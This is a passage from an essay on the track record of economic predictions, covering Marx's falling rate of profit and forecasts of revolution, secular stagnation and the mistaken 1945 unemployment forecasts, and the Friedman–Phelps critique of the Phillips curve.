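The new method raises the rate of profit at the old wage, as the theorem implies, even though the ratio of seed to wages rises from 1 to 4. The rate of profit falls below its original level only if the wage rises by more than a third. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) works out general conditions for the case in the last row, where workers win a large enough raise to keep the rate of exploitation constant and the rate of profit falls. Okishio came to doubt that real wages would stay constant in the long run.

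A Marxist who accepts Okishio's assumptions can use this reply to defend the falling rate of profit, but must then give up absolute immiseration, because under those assumptions the rate can fall only if workers become better off. Relative immiseration is still possible. In the third row, workers earn 50% more, but their share of output shrinks and the rate of profit falls.

Other Marxists reject Okishio's framework. *The Okishio Theorem*, a hostile "obituary", lists eight premises behind the theorem, including stable prices before the innovation and equal profit rates after it. In *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, Freeman follows the economy through time instead of comparing equilibria, and finds that the rate of profit can then fall even at constant real wages. If a firm buys a machine for £100 and technical progress halves the price the next year, the firm still has to earn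 a return on £100. Past investors take a real loss, but new investors pay only £50, and Okishio's result concerns the return they can expect. Freeman's argument shows that the theorem depends on how economists value capital, but not that returns on new investment must decline.

### What has happened to the rate of profit

British figures from Marx's own century don't fit his law that the rate of profit tends to fall. Allen estimates that the rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, then stayed roughly level until the First World War. Marx, writing in the 1860s, thought he had to explain why the rate of profit had not fallen faster. Allen's measure, unlike Marx's, uses market prices, excludes wages from capital and makes no deduction for depreciation, but these differences seem unlikely to make a long decline look like a doubling.

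The evidence since 1960 is more favourable. In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021) divided the profits of many countries by the value of their capital stocks. This rate, too, uses market prices rather than Marx's labour values. They criticised earlier researchers for weighting national profit rates by output, because the world rate is an average weighted by capital. The full database covers up to 170 countries, but missing exchange-rate data reduced the sample to about 25 in the 1960s and around twice as many later. Using every available country makes the sample change over time, while using only the 25 with complete data excludes China and India. The table gives the average yearly change in the rate of profit when Basu and colleagues adjusted for differences in purchasing power.

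| Countries | 1960–1980 | 1981–2019 | 1960–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available each year | −0.70% | −0.09% | −0.25% |
| The same 25 throughout | −1.24% | −0.32% | −0.52% |

Over 59 years these trends would reduce a 15% rate of profit to about 13% or 11%. Using market exchange rates gives similar results. Most of the decline came before the early 1980s, after which the rate partly recovered and then slowly drifted down. *Measuring the World Rate of Profit* (2026), which applies several definitions of profit to 32 countries, also finds that the rate fell.

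Basu and colleagues attribute the whole decline to falling output per unit of capital. Profit's share of income rose by about 0.27% a year in the 25 countries, which would take it from a third to about 39% over sixty years. They consider this pattern exactly in line with Marx, and the Marxist economist Michael Roberts calls the results "compelling in support of Marx's law". The pattern matches the mechanism in *Capital*, but conventional growth theory also predicts declining returns when a country with little capital accumulates it quickly, as Western Europe and Japan did after the Second World War. The figures therefore don't favour Marx over his rivals, and sixty years of mild decline gives little reason to expect capitalism to break down. Even sympathetic analysts don't use the trend to predict when crises will come. International Viewpoint's *Global profits an upward turn* concludes from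 profits in the 2020s that the major economies, apart from Germany, are not heading for a slump.

### Where the revolutions came

Near the end of *Capital Volume One*, Marx described large capitalists ruining small ones until a few magnates face a huge working class trained and organised by factory work. Private ownership then obstructs production, the workers revolt, and "the expropriators are expropriated". He called the process as inexorable as a natural law, and quoted the *Manifesto*'s statement that the victory of the proletariat, or wage workers, was inevitable. He gave no date but expected the change to take far less time than the rise of capitalism had.

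This argument implied that revolution would come first where industry was most developed. In 1847 Engels expected it in at least England, America, France and Germany, and thought it would advance fastest in England. Marx and Engels sometimes also predicted when revolution would come. The *Manifesto* predicted that a middle-class revolution in Germany would lead immediately to a workers' revolution. The middle-class revolution began within weeks but failed, and no workers' revolution followed. Engels had also predicted an imminent revolution in England, a prediction he later put down to his "youthful ardour".

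Workers have never overthrown capitalism in Britain or the United States. Marxists came to power by revolution in Russia in 1917, when roughly four-fifths of the population were peasants, and later in other largely agricultural countries such as China, Vietnam and Cuba. Among the leading industrial countries, workers came closest to overthrowing capitalism in Germany. In 1918, after defeat in war, workers' and soldiers' councils helped to bring down the monarchy, but the Social Democrats, the party that most German workers supported, chose a parliamentary republic and used troops against the revolutionary left. A forecaster who predicted no successful workers' revolution would have been right for every advanced country in every decade since 1848.

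Several of Marx's premises failed together, as wages rose, workers gained the vote, and governments introduced pensions and insurance. The sociologist Robert Merton added that socialist agitation itself helped change the outcome. Engels complained to Marx as early as 1858 that the English working class was becoming more and more bourgeois. Lenin later argued that profits from the colonies allowed capitalists to buy off the better-paid workers. That may help explain Britain, but it fits Sweden much less well, because Sweden had almost no colonies.

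### Revisions before and after 1917

Marx restricted his own forecast late in life. In 1877 he drafted a reply to a Russian critic, saying that his sketch of how capitalism arose in Western Europe did not describe a path every people must follow. He gave the example of ancient Rome, where peasants lost their land but became an idle crowd rather than wage workers. In 1881 he told the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich that he had expressly limited the historical inevitability of this process to Western Europe, and that Russia's village communes might become the basis of a new society. A year later he and Engels wrote that the communes could do so if a Russian revolution set off workers' revolutions in the West and each supported the other.

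These letters show that Marx did not rule out a revolution in Russia. He wrote them decades before 1917, so they are not excuses for a failed prediction. But he did not withdraw his forecast for Western Europe in them, and that forecast failed. The condition about Western revolutions was not met either, and Stalin's government destroyed what remained of the communes when it forced peasants onto collective farms.

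Eduard Bernstein, a German Social Democrat who had been close to Engels, proposed a far larger revision in *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899). He argued that the number of property owners was growing, that small and medium-sized firms were surviving alongside large ones, and that workers' conditions were improving. He also thought credit, cartels and better communications were making general crises less likely. He concluded that socialists should stop waiting for a collapse and pursue reform through elections and trade unions. Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, answered that Marx had never held a theory of automatic breakdown and that "growing misery" meant a widening social gap. Rosa Luxemburg replied that credit would make crises worse.

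Bernstein was largely right about wages, small firms and the prospects for reform. Luxemburg was closer to the truth about crises, as the depression of the 1930s showed. Bernstein had assumed that recent trends would continue, and the calm of the 1890s misled him much as Engels' pause had misled Marx.

In November 1917, the young Italian socialist Antonio Gramsci called the Bolshevik seizure of power "the revolution against Karl Marx's *Capital*". He wrote that in Russia the book had belonged more to the bourgeoisie than to the workers, because it seemed to prove that the country needed a long period of capitalism before a workers' revolution. Gramsci approved of the Bolsheviks for refusing to wait. He thought Marx had foreseen what was foreseeable but could not have foreseen a European war so long and so destructive. This defence is reasonable, and anyone who makes it accepts Popper's point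 that prophecy requires conditions to stay in place.

### The successes, and what the reinterpretations kept

Sympathetic readers point to other forecasts that did much better. Marx expected large firms to displace small ones as the main owners of capital. In the United States, the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s, according to Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). This strongly supports his forecast, although small firms remain numerous and pension funds have spread share ownership far more widely than he expected. The *Manifesto* also described capitalists spreading across the globe in search of markets, when most people still lived from farming.

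Marx's forecast of recurrent crises deserves less credit. Britain had suffered financial crises in 1825, 1837 and 1847, so anyone extending the pattern would have predicted more. Marx and Engels also expected each crisis to be more threatening than the last. The crash of 1929 fits that claim, but the generation after 1945 had unusually mild recessions. Still, Marx's theory led him to treat crises as a normal product of capitalism, which was a sounder view than that of the many economists who regarded them as accidents.

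The reinterpretations have left some of the theory's claims testable and others not. Relative immiseration is a weaker claim than absolute immiseration, but economists can check it against labour's share of income, and it could turn out false. The restriction to Western Europe also left a claim that events could contradict. The Marxist writer Chris Harman complained that some fellow Marxists keep the law of the falling rate of profit but seem to rob it of its force by writing the "countervailing tendencies" into its name. They can then attribute a fall in profits to the tendency and a rise to the countervailing tendencies, so the law fits either outcome. To make it a forecast again, a Marxist would have to say how quickly capital must grow relative to labour, and how far exploitation can rise to offset that growth. The prediction of revolution will remain untestable as long as its adherents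 decline to give a date.

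## The post-war depression that did not come and the secular stagnation thesis

Unlike Malthus and Ehrlich, who feared that population would grow too fast, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen warned the American Economic Association in December 1938 that slower population growth would leave the United States with lasting unemployment. By then the country had gone through nine years of depression and incomplete recovery. During the Second World War, economists who shared much of his reasoning forecast that mass unemployment would return after the war, but employers instead ran short of workers.

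### Hansen's argument

Households don't spend all their income, so firms can sell everything they make at full employment only if someone else spends as much as households save. Most of that spending is investment, which means firms buying buildings and machinery. If investment falls short, firms lay off workers, and income drops until people save only as much as firms invest. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made this idea famous in 1936 and concluded that an economy could remain stuck with high unemployment.

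In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, the published version of his address, Hansen (1939) attributed nineteenth-century investment to inventions, new territory and population growth. A growing population needs more houses, power stations and factories. He estimated that population growth had accounted for about 40% of investment in western Europe and 60% in the United States. But American population growth was slowing. The population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s, and compared with that decade it was growing by only half as much in the 1930s and was expected by demographers to grow by a third as much in the 1940s. Settlers had also run out of new land. Technology remained, but many inventions now saved capital as well as labour, and no new industry that needed as much capital as railways or cars had appeared in the 1930s. Hansen doubted that cheap loans would help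 much, because he thought firms invest mainly when they expect profits.

He called the result secular stagnation, where "secular" means long-term, and described it as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed on themselves". He gave no date or probability, and he thought new industries might still emerge. He also wanted the government to spend heavily if national income threatened to fall below about $60 billion, and to taper off as it approached $70 billion. He put full employment higher, at about $80 billion, but feared rising costs and prices above $70 billion. The economic historian O'Rourke therefore describes the thesis as a claim about what may happen unless the government acts, and considers it at least as much a policy prescription as a prediction.

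### The wartime forecasts

Paul Samuelson, a former student of Hansen's who later won a Nobel Prize, gave the most quoted warning in a chapter of *Postwar Economic Problems*, edited by Harris (1943). He wrote that if the war ended within six months and the government hurriedly demobilised the armed forces, dropped price controls and cut its deficit to the levels of the 1930s, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" that any economy had ever faced (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, 2012). The following year, in The New Republic's *Unemployment Ahead*, he correctly argued that the country had produced far less before the war than it could have. This added to his worries, because greater capacity meant that someone had to buy more goods to keep everyone employed.

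Samuelson's warning was conditional, and apart from the date, its conditions were largely met. The armed forces shrank from 12.2 million people in the first half of 1945 to 3.4 million a year later, and government spending fell by more than 60%. Most price controls were gone by the end of 1946, and the federal budget was in surplus in 1947.

The official forecast came on 15 August 1945, the day after Japan surrendered. The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which managed the return to a civilian economy, expected at least five million unemployed within three months and thought the number might reach about eight million by spring. In the same report, the office promised that the country would not return to long periods of mass unemployment, so it was forecasting a severe shock rather than permanent stagnation. The office's director, John Snyder, signed the report but later disowned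 the figure in an interview with Hess (1968), *John W. Snyder Oral History Interview, February 7, 1968*. He blamed economists his predecessor had hired, and mentioned talk that they wanted a large number to help get a full employment bill through Congress.

### How a modest error about spending grows

The government's economists relied on consumption functions, which are formulas for how much households spend at each level of income. In a simple example, investment and government spending total 40, so income is Y = C + 40, and households spend C = 20 + 0.6Y. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.4Y = 60, so the forecast for income is 150. If households instead spend 10 more at every level of income, then C = 30 + 0.6Y, 0.4Y = 70, and income is 175. At an income of 150, households would spend 120 rather than the expected 110, which is 9% more than forecast. Income ends up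 17% above the forecast because each purchase becomes someone else's income, and that person spends 60% of it.

The effect on unemployment is larger still. If full employment requires an income of 180 and jobs rise in proportion to income, the first function implies 17% unemployment and the second 3%.

*Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick 1947) explains how Everett Hagen, an economist at the reconversion office, made the government's projections. He first estimated the spending he thought did not depend on current income, such as government purchases, investment and cars. He then used data from 1929 to 1940 to predict how spending on services and on goods such as food and clothing would vary with income, and solved for total output. He divided output by output per worker to get employment, then subtracted employment and the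 armed forces from the labour force to get unemployment. In his equations an extra dollar of independent spending raised output by about $1.40, compared with $2.50 in the simple example, but the final subtraction still magnified any mistake.

### What happened, and who expected it

Sapir (1949), in *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, compared these projections with the outcome. Michael Sapir had worked on a similar government forecast himself. The figures for the first quarter of 1946 are:

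| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total output ($ billion a year) | 161.8 | 183.7 |
| Government spending | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private investment, including net exports | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| Consumer spending | 99.5 | 121.0 |
| Civilian employment (millions) | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Unemployment | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Even allowing for a small rise in prices, consumers bought far more than Hagen expected. The government also cut its spending more sharply than he had assumed, so the economy withstood a larger cut than the one he thought would cause mass unemployment. Civilian employment was 4.8 million higher than he forecast, and the labour force was 3.6 million smaller. The armed forces were also 3 million smaller, which offset part of the error in his unemployment forecast.

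Hagen's forecast of unemployment was 5.4 million too high. A forecast that unemployment would stay at its level in the first half of 1945, 0.8 million, would have missed by 1.9 million. Hagen's output forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast. He predicted a fall of 22%, and output fell by about 15% after adjusting for prices.

His "more favourable" and "less favourable" projections differed by almost four million unemployed in the spring of 1947. But both put unemployment at 8.1 million in the first quarter of 1946, so they gave no range for the quarter that mattered most.

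Several economists had expected a boom. On 30 August 1945, the Econometric Institute, a private forecasting firm, predicted that 2.3 million people would be unemployed the following May, and the census recorded that number. Josef Steindl, an economist at Oxford, forecast in September that pent-up demand would start a boom in the spring. Rufus Tucker's projections, published in January 1945, implied that unemployment would average about 4 million in the year after the war. Hagen's figure was 6 million, and the actual average was 2.1 million.

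The best-known dissenter was Wladimir Woytinsky, an economist at the Bureau of Employment Security. His *Postwar Economic Perspectives* began with what had happened after the First World War. He reasoned that people save in wartime for the cars, houses and holidays they can't yet have, then spend when peace comes. He forecast 2.3 million unemployed for August 1946, and the actual number was 2.1 million. He published this forecast only in March 1946, although Sapir reports that he had formed his main judgments by the previous autumn. Woytinsky forecast slightly less output than Hagen did, and got the number of jobs right partly because he expected output per worker to fall more than it did. He later called the accuracy of his wartime estimates largely accidental.

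### The forecasters' post-mortems

Hagen defended his method in February 1946 but said he had made three mistakes. He had overlooked how many discharged soldiers would rest before looking for work. He had also missed a tax incentive for manufacturers to keep their workers while refitting their factories. Until the end of 1945, an extra dollar of wages cost some firms only 14.5 cents after tax. Finally, he had underestimated spending on food and other non-durable goods.

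Lawrence Klein, who later built some of the main forecasting models of the American economy, thought that third mistake was the crucial one. According to Sapir, Klein argued that households first decide how much to spend in total and then what to buy. During the war, people who could not buy cars had saved the money, and the government's forecasters assumed they would keep saving it until factories made enough cars. After the war, people spent it on clothes, restaurant meals and travel instead. In the summer of 1945, Klein had made his own forecast with a Keynesian model in which households decided their total spending first, and he correctly predicted inflation and low unemployment. He did not publish the forecast, so he got little credit for it at the time. In *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product*, Klein (1946) conceded that economists who had warned of deflation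 should have recommended the opposite policies (quoted in Econlib 2012).

Sapir tested this explanation by correcting one error at a time in the government's model. The table gives the resulting forecasts of total output, in billions of dollars a year.

| Correction | Late 1945 | Early 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 162 |
| Spending that Hagen estimated independently of income | 173 | 167 |
| Household income after tax at each level of output | 171 | 172 |
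| A single function for all consumer spending | 177 | 170 |
| Actual output | 185 | 184 |

The forecasts need more than one correction. The second is for policy, since Congress cut taxes further and gave veterans more generous benefits than the forecasters had assumed. Some critics thought the gloomy forecasts had encouraged these policies, which would make the forecasts partly self-defeating. Sapir doubted that economists had so much influence, and the rapid cuts in government spending support his view. He placed more weight on the mood after the war, when veterans and civilians wanted to enjoy themselves and businesses were optimistic. He also thought the forecasters, being young, were too little aware of what had followed earlier wars.

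Woytinsky blamed the forecasting method in *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* (Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues, 1947). He calculated that errors of about 3% in the labour force, output, productivity and working hours could together make the unemployment forecast wrong by eight million. He also thought Hagen had started out believing a depression was coming and then found regression lines to confirm it. In the same volume, Clark Warburton objected that Hagen had ignored the money supply, which the Federal Reserve had allowed to grow greatly.

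Woytinsky's criticism of the unemployment figure is convincing, but he went too far in rejecting models altogether, since Klein used one and got the direction right. Klein drew the better conclusion that forecasters should give a range and its probability. His example was a 70% chance that output would be within $13 billion of $170 billion. From such a forecast, a reader could see that unemployment might be several million higher or lower.

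### New theories of consumption

The failure and Simon Kuznets's historical estimates of saving both made economists less confident in simple consumption functions. In the example above, households and the government together leave 40 of an income of 150 unconsumed, or 27%. If income doubled to 300, the same function would leave 33% unconsumed. As a country grew richer, it would therefore need to invest an ever larger share of its income, as the stagnationists feared. But Kuznets's figures suggested that Americans had saved a roughly constant share of their income for decades while becoming much richer.

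James Duesenberry proposed in 1949 that people judge their spending by their neighbours' and by what they are used to, so they resist cutting it when their income drops. In the 1950s, Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg argued that people spread their resources over their whole lives, and Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that spending depends on the income people expect in the long run. If a worker with forty years to live loses $300 of income for one year, a consumption function with a slope of 0.8 predicts that he will cut his spending by $240 that year. If he spreads the loss over the rest of his life, he will cut it by only about $7.50 a year. The same reasoning implies that families holding war bonds will spend more than equally paid families without savings. These theories explain post-war spending much better than the earlier consumption functions did, though the economists who proposed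 them already knew the outcome.

### Whether wartime figures can settle the question

Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity*, rejects the conventional picture of peak prosperity from 1943 to 1945 followed by much worse years. During the war, the government bought much of the output and fixed prices, so statisticians had no market prices for comparing a bomber with a car. Unemployment was low partly because millions of men had been conscripted. Higgs also disputes that consumers paid for the post-war boom by running down their wartime savings, and credits businesses' renewed confidence that the government would respect private property.

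The steep fall in measured output in 1946 was in military production, though someone could present it as the predicted depression. In April 1946 President Truman announced that civilian production was higher than ever (Truman Library, 1946). The unemployment figures are also open to question. Tucker noted that his forecast of 4 million unemployed looks better if veterans at college or on a special weekly benefit are counted. Even so, rising prices and widespread shortages are hard to reconcile with a forecast that people would buy too little.

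Hansen's longer-term thesis also fared badly. The American population grew by about 19 million in the 1940s, whereas the forecast he cited implied about 5 million, and unemployment averaged under 5% from 1948 to 1969. In his defense, the government remained much larger than before the war, which met his condition that it should act. But private investment was also strong, and he had expected opportunities for it to dwindle.

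### The revival after 2013

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the thesis in a speech at the International Monetary Fund in November 2013. He suggested that the interest rate needed for full employment might have fallen to 2 or 3 percentage points below inflation. Central banks can't cut rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. If inflation is only 1%, central banks can't easily push rates more than about 1 percentage point below it, so saving may exceed investment for years. Summers and other supporters pointed to slower population growth, cheaper capital goods and greater inequality, since rich people save more of their income. Like Hansen, he recommended more public investment.

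The next eight years appeared to support Summers. The Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero until the end of 2015 and returned it there in 2020, while the European Central Bank's deposit rate was negative from 2014 to 2022. American unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019, but his thesis allowed for full employment if interest rates were very low or deficits were large.

Then inflation rose, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Unemployment stayed below 4% throughout 2023, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that full employment required exceptionally low interest rates. Summers, who had warned in 2021 that government spending would cause inflation, said by early 2023 that he no longer expected secular stagnation to return. He thought larger deficits and more investment in green energy had raised the interest rate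 consistent with full employment. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed, arguing that the forces behind low rates, such as ageing populations and demand for safe assets, remained.

At the end of 2025, ten-year US government debt still paid nearly 2% above inflation, compared with about 1% below it in 2021. This favours Summers's later view over Blanchard's, although rates could yet fall. The rise in rates doesn't refute the original thesis, because the government had done much of what Summers recommended by borrowing and spending heavily. But the thesis had added little as a forecast. Someone with no theory of saving and investment who assumed in 2013 that interest rates would stay low would also have been right until 2021 and wrong from 2022.

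## Friedman and Phelps on inflation and unemployment

In the late 1960s, the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted that a well-known relationship between inflation and unemployment would break down if governments tried to exploit it, and in the 1970s it did. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, rank this prediction among the greatest successes by a macroeconomist in forecasting beyond the available data. It is probably the best-known case of an economic theory correctly contradicting an established pattern, although part of its reputation comes from events the theory did not explain.

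### The curve and the menu

A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics, published the pattern in 1958. In *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, he reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are unemployed, and that wages fall only slowly when many are, because workers resist cuts. He fitted this curve to British data for 1861 to 1913:

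yearly wage growth (%) = 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394) − 0.9

Phillips's formula gives wage growth of 2.8% a year at 2% unemployment and zero at 5.5%. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, wages can grow at the same rate without pushing up prices. Phillips therefore thought prices would be stable with unemployment a little under 2.5%.

The curve also fitted years that Phillips had not used to estimate it. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged almost 11%, and wages fell by 0.60% a year, close to the 0.56% fall the curve implied. For 1953 to 1957 the curve was never wrong by more than 0.2 percentage points, though only after Phillips assumed that wages respond to unemployment with a seven-month delay. He called his conclusions tentative and expected exceptions when import prices rose very fast, as in 1951, when wages grew by 10.5% and the curve implied 5.2%.

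Two years later Paul Samuelson, who had warned of mass unemployment after the war, and Robert Solow sketched an American version that related unemployment directly to price inflation. They guessed that stable prices would require 5 to 6% unemployment, and that 3% unemployment would mean inflation of 4 to 5%. They said the curve offered a "menu of choice" over the next few years and warned that policy might shift it later, but Mankiw and Reis think most readers remembered only the menu. According to Gordon's *The History of the Phillips Curve* (2011), advisers to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson thought the previous government had chosen too much unemployment, and they recommended large tax cuts. Congress passed these in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War then stimulated the economy further.

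### Why the trade-off should disappear

Friedman objected that workers and employers care about real wages, not wages in dollars. In his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), he described an economy in which everyone expects prices to rise by 20% a year. People would write the 20% into wage contracts, so real wages would be the same as with stable prices, and there would be no reason for unemployment to be lower.

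Unexpected inflation can temporarily lower unemployment. Suppose the central bank stimulates spending without warning. A firm sees strong demand for its product, raises its price and offers higher wages to attract staff. Workers still expect other prices to rise at the old rate, so they see the offer as a real increase, and more of them take jobs. Labour also becomes cheaper for the firm in real terms, because the price of its product has risen more than the wage. Unemployment falls until workers notice that prices in general are rising faster. They then demand larger raises, and employment returns to its earlier level, but inflation remains higher than before.

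Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had reached much the same conclusion shortly before Friedman did. He argued that the curve shifts up by one point for every extra point of inflation that people expect. In a simple form:

inflation = expected inflation + a(u* − u)

Here u is unemployment, a measures how strongly inflation responds to it, and u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation equals what people expected. Friedman called u* the natural rate of unemployment. It depends on factors like how easily workers hear of vacancies and how costly it is for them to move, so it can change over time.

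Suppose u* is 5%, the government holds unemployment at 3%, a is 0.5 and people initially expect 2% inflation. The two-point gap adds one point to inflation, making it 3% in the first year. If people then expect 3%, inflation is 4% in the second year, and it keeps rising. The table compares this with two other assumptions about expectations.

| Year | People always expect 2% | People add half of any inflation above 2% | People expect last year's inflation |
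|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 3.75% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 3.9% | 6% |
| Long run | 3% | 4% | Keeps rising |

The first column shows a stable Phillips curve, and the last shows the forecast of Friedman and Phelps. In their forecast, if the government lets unemployment return to 5% after the fourth year, inflation stays at 6%. To bring inflation back to 2%, the government would have to accept, for example, four years of 7% unemployment.

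All three columns start with the same figure, so economists could not have used a brief boom to tell them apart. Phelps suggested that earlier researchers had found a stable curve because expected inflation had varied little, and that they had probably averaged several curves that lay close together.

Friedman presented his version to the American Economic Association in December 1967. He was firm that no permanent trade-off existed but much less definite about timing. His personal judgment was that the initial effects of unexpected inflation would last two to five years and that full adjustment might take a couple of decades. He said economists had no accurate way to estimate the natural rate.

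### What happened to American inflation

These are annual averages from official figures, with inflation measured by consumer prices.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1970 | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| 1983 | 9.6% | 3.2% |

The clearest evidence for Friedman and Phelps is the comparison between 1964 and 1970. Unemployment was about 5% in both years, but inflation was more than four points higher in 1970. The Phillips curve had shifted upwards after several years of very low unemployment, as they had predicted.

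Inflation was already rising when Friedman spoke, so anyone who extended the trend would also have predicted higher inflation for 1969 and 1970. Friedman's theory also predicted whether returning to 5% unemployment would bring back the inflation rate of 1964, which was harder to foresee. Economists with large statistical models forecast inflation less accurately than either the trend or Friedman's theory. Gordon recalls that they treated 4% unemployment as full employment, and that inflation exceeded their forecasts year after year.

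Critics tested the theory almost immediately. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, describe studies by Solow, James Tobin and Gordon which found that expected inflation raised actual inflation by less than one for one, as in the middle column of the earlier table. As the researchers added more years of data, their estimates rose, reaching one by 1972. Thomas Sargent also showed that the tests were flawed because the researchers had assumed that people expect a rise in inflation to last. Before 1950 such rises had usually faded, so sensible people would have expected them to fade. Gordon later found that a one-point rise in past inflation went with a 0.4-point rise in current inflation between 1892 and 1929, and with a rise of about one point between 1954 and 1980.

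The theory explains the mid-1970s less well. Unemployment of 5.6% in 1974 was close to most later estimates of the natural rate, so inflation should have stayed near its 1973 level of about 6%. It reached 11% because oil prices had roughly quadrupled, food had become more expensive and the government had lifted price controls. Higher oil prices also left households with less to spend on other things, which put people out of work. Gordon therefore adds a term for such supply shocks to the equation. Friedman acknowledged in 1976 that higher inflation had recently often come with higher unemployment, whereas his theory implied no lasting relationship between them. Oil prices caused much of the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, although Mankiw and Reis count it as a success for Friedman. The shift between 1964 and 1970 is better evidence for the theory, since it came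 three years before the oil crisis.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, another Chicago economist, drew a general warning from the episode in 1976. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so their behaviour changes when policy changes, and statistical relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. Hall and Sargent repeat Sargent's illustration from American football, in which a team has four attempts to advance ten yards and often kicks the ball away on the fourth. If the league cut the attempts to three, teams would start kicking on the third, although records of past games would show almost no team doing so.

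An extrapolation is least reliable when someone acts on it. Friedman and Phelps could do better because they could explain why the Phillips curve existed. They predicted how the pattern would fail if governments held unemployment too low. They published this forecast before most of the evidence arrived, when the pattern still seemed to fit a century of British data. The forecast also assumed that people eventually notice rising prices, which is easy to believe. Friedman and Phelps did not have to rely on deduction alone, either. Gordon suspects that the idea developed at Chicago because several economists there had advised Latin American governments and had seen that high inflation did not bring low unemployment.

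Lucas and others then derived a bolder forecast from similar premises. They assumed that people make the best possible use of all available information and that prices adjust at once, which implies that predictable monetary policy can't affect output even briefly. But Gordon and Frederic Mishkin each found in the early 1980s that expected changes in the money supply had strong short-run effects on output, and Lucas later admitted that he had retreated from his view. Later models allowed for slow price changes. According to Mankiw and Reis, Laurence Ball showed in 1994 that these models implied an economic boom whenever a central bank announced that it would reduce inflation, but such booms almost never happen.

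### Whether the forecast was new

James Forder, a historian of economic thought, disputes the usual story of how economists reacted. In *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique*, he argues that they routinely discussed the effect of expectations well before 1967. In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, he finds that readers in the 1960s did not take Samuelson and Solow's 1960 article as a case for inflation. He traces much of what he calls a myth to Friedman's Nobel lecture, in which Friedman said that economists had naively accepted a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth" of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, replies that revisionists are excusing Samuelson for a real mistake.

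Forder is right that the idea was not new. Samuelson and Solow mentioned in 1960 that some other economists expected inflation to accelerate unless the government stopped it, and they left the question open. But economists who knew that expectations mattered still disagreed about how much. A permanent trade-off exists only if a rise in expected inflation feeds less than fully into wages and prices, and Solow and Tobin were still reporting a partial effect in 1968. Friedman and Phelps therefore deserve credit more for being right about the disputed size of the effect than for opposing a united profession.

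### Inflation that failed to fall

The equation also implies that inflation should keep falling while unemployment is above the natural rate. After the financial crisis, annual American unemployment ranged from 7.4 to 9.6% between 2009 and 2013. With u* at 5%, a at 0.5 and inflation starting at 2%, the accelerating version, in which people expect last year's inflation, implies that prices would be falling by about 7% a year by 2013. Inflation excluding food and energy stayed between about 1 and 2%, which economists called the missing disinflation. In *The death of acceleration*, Krugman (2018) wrote that the accelerating version "used to look like" a good description of inflation, and gave the slump of the early 1980s as an example.

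Even that slump is hard to fit. Inflation fell by more than ten points between 1980 and 1983, but with *a* = 0.5 and a natural rate of 6%, unemployment would account for a fall of only four or five points. A larger value of *a* would explain the early 1980s but make the missing disinflation harder to explain. Some economists concluded that the curve had been steep in the 1980s and had since flattened.

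Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, tested this by comparing American states. Nakamura (2022), a co-author, illustrated the method with a recession that hits Texas but not Illinois, and asked how much further inflation falls in Texas. Both states have the same central bank, so a change in long-run expectations about its policy should affect both equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Hazell and colleagues found that the slope was small even in the early 1980s and has declined only modestly since. They attribute most of the fall in inflation at that time to people changing their minds about long-run monetary policy, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply. Since the 1990s people have expected low inflation to continue, and after 2009 inflation fell almost as much as these estimates imply. For instance, if people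 always expect 2% inflation and a is 0.2, unemployment of 9.6% gives inflation of about 1%.

This explanation supports Friedman and Phelps on the importance of expectations but weakens their forecast of accelerating inflation. The sequence of 3, 4, 5 and 6% requires the auxiliary assumption that people expect last year's inflation to continue. If they trust the central bank, unemployment can stay away from the natural rate for years without inflation accelerating. A defender can reply that people would lose that trust if the central bank tried to exploit it, which repeats Friedman and Phelps's original argument. Economists can check part of this explanation with surveys of expected inflation.

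### Whether anyone can measure the natural rate

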